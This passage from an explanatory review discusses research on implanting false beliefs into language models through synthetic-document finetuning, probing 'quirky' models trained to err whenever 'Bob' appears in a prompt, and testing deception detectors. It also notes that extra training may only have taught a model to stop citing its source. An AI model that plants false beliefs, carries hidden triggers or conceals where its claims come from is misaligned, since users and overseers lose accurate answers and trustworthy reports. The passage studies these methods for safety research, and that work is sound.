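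Models trained with this method gave up their claims under push-back more often than SDF models did. The claims in the main test came from the same generator as the training claims, and belief rates were lower on claims from two public datasets, reaching only about 0.6 after training on 4,000 claims. A model with 27 billion parameters acted on about 90% of the claims, but the rate at which it did so without citing the prompt was at most 20%. An extra round of training that penalised citing the prompt raised the belief rate, but Sutradhar and Roger point out that it may only have taught the model not to mention its source.

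### When the truth stays readable

A model can also give systematically false answers while its activations still carry the right ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained eight models on 12 datasets to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of error when "Bob" did. In Bob's version of addition, for example, the first digit of the sum is one too high, so he accepts 45 + 32 = 87.

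They then trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. They scored each probe on a scale from 0% (no better than a probe trained on Bob's false answers) to 100% (as good as a probe trained and tested on Alice's true ones). The best method scored 89%, and it still scored 75% when trained only on easy questions from Alice and tested on hard ones from Bob. Probes worked best in the middle layers, while probes in later layers sometimes followed Bob's answers instead.

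Unsupervised probes did worse. CCS scored 54% on the harder test when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained, as its inventors intended, on everyone's questions.

Probes find the truth in quirky models but often miss it after SDF, probably because the two kinds of model are trained differently. A quirky model still has to answer correctly for Alice, so its training rewards keeping the right answers available. SDF never rewards a model for retaining the fact that cakes bake at 350°F. The false answers alone don't show which kind of model produced them, and a probe for the truth helps only with quirky models.

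Bob's answers may not count as lies, though. In several of the datasets, the question is what Bob thinks, for example whether he thinks a given city is in the northern hemisphere. A model that gives Bob's mistaken view is answering that question correctly.

### Whether the models really believe it

Researchers who implant a claim they know is false can't assume that the model believes it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) report in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that they had hoped fine-tuning would produce models whose beliefs were known. They came to think it doesn't, because the only way to check whether an implant has worked is to run the same tests used on any other model.

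These tests are hard to interpret because a model's beliefs can change with the prompt. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very difficult to make Gemini drop this identity. When prompts from an honesty benchmark cast Gemini as a character, such as a secret service agent, it almost always returned to its own identity when told to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues suggest that the Qwen prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, while the benchmark prompts only got it to play a role.

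An animal's beliefs are easier to infer than a language model's. A hungry dog that ignores a bowl probably doesn't know there is food in it, and we can infer this because we are fairly sure what the dog wants. It is much less clear what a language model wants, if anything, and a model that only converses takes no actions apart from its words that could contradict them. Smith and colleagues therefore treat belief pragmatically, and say that a model believes something to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict what it does.

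Slocum and colleagues tried to rule out role-play by instructing the original model to pretend that each claim was true. When a wrong answer would cause real harm, this model stopped pretending much more often than SDF models abandoned the claim, at least for subtle claims and events before the cutoff. This is good evidence that SDF does more than make a model role-play, though it can't rule out role-play that never stops.

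Using these experiments to study coherence is also somewhat circular. Slocum and colleagues count a claim as deeply believed partly because the model applies it consistently across subjects, so the deepest implants are consistent partly by definition. This matters when asking whether probes measure beliefs, but much less when asking whether coherence is evidence of truth. The model's answers and probe readings can all agree with the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, whether the model believes it or only behaves throughout as if it did.

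### Implanted errors and natural ones

None of these experiments tested errors that a model learned from its original training data. Like those errors, implanted beliefs come from learning to predict text. If many web pages repeat a mistake because they copied it from one another, they share a source, as synthetic documents do, and could affect a model in much the same way.

Implanted beliefs differ from natural errors mainly in how concentrated their training data is. Each of Slocum and colleagues' implants came from about 20 million tokens on a single subject, added after the model had learned almost everything else. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that this kind of training leaves a recognisable mark on a model's activations, and its test cases include the claims about cakes and Roman concrete. Slocum and colleagues found such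 marks even when the model was processing unrelated web pages. Their models sometimes brought up the implanted subject where it was irrelevant, although mixing in ordinary text and adding a special marker to each document reduced this. A natural error that a model absorbed gradually, along with everything else, would probably leave no such mark. It would also lack the surprised tone that may have helped the probes, so the probes would probably detect natural errors less well than they detected implants.

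Natural errors might also be easier to catch because their consequences are less often written down. Slocum and colleagues had a language model work out the consequences of each falsehood and write them into thousands of documents, which people who repeat a common misconception rarely do. Someone who believes that cakes need 450°F won't usually publish a matching maintenance schedule for bakery ovens, and the engineers who do publish such schedules will have measured real ovens. A model trained on both kinds of text could end up with beliefs that conflict across subjects, which a cross-domain check might detect.

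This advantage disappears when the misconception belongs to a developed body of thought, such as astrology or a discredited medical theory, whose followers have written at length about its consequences. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they implanted isolated facts, not large systems of connected beliefs, so their experiments don't show how a model would handle a large false system.
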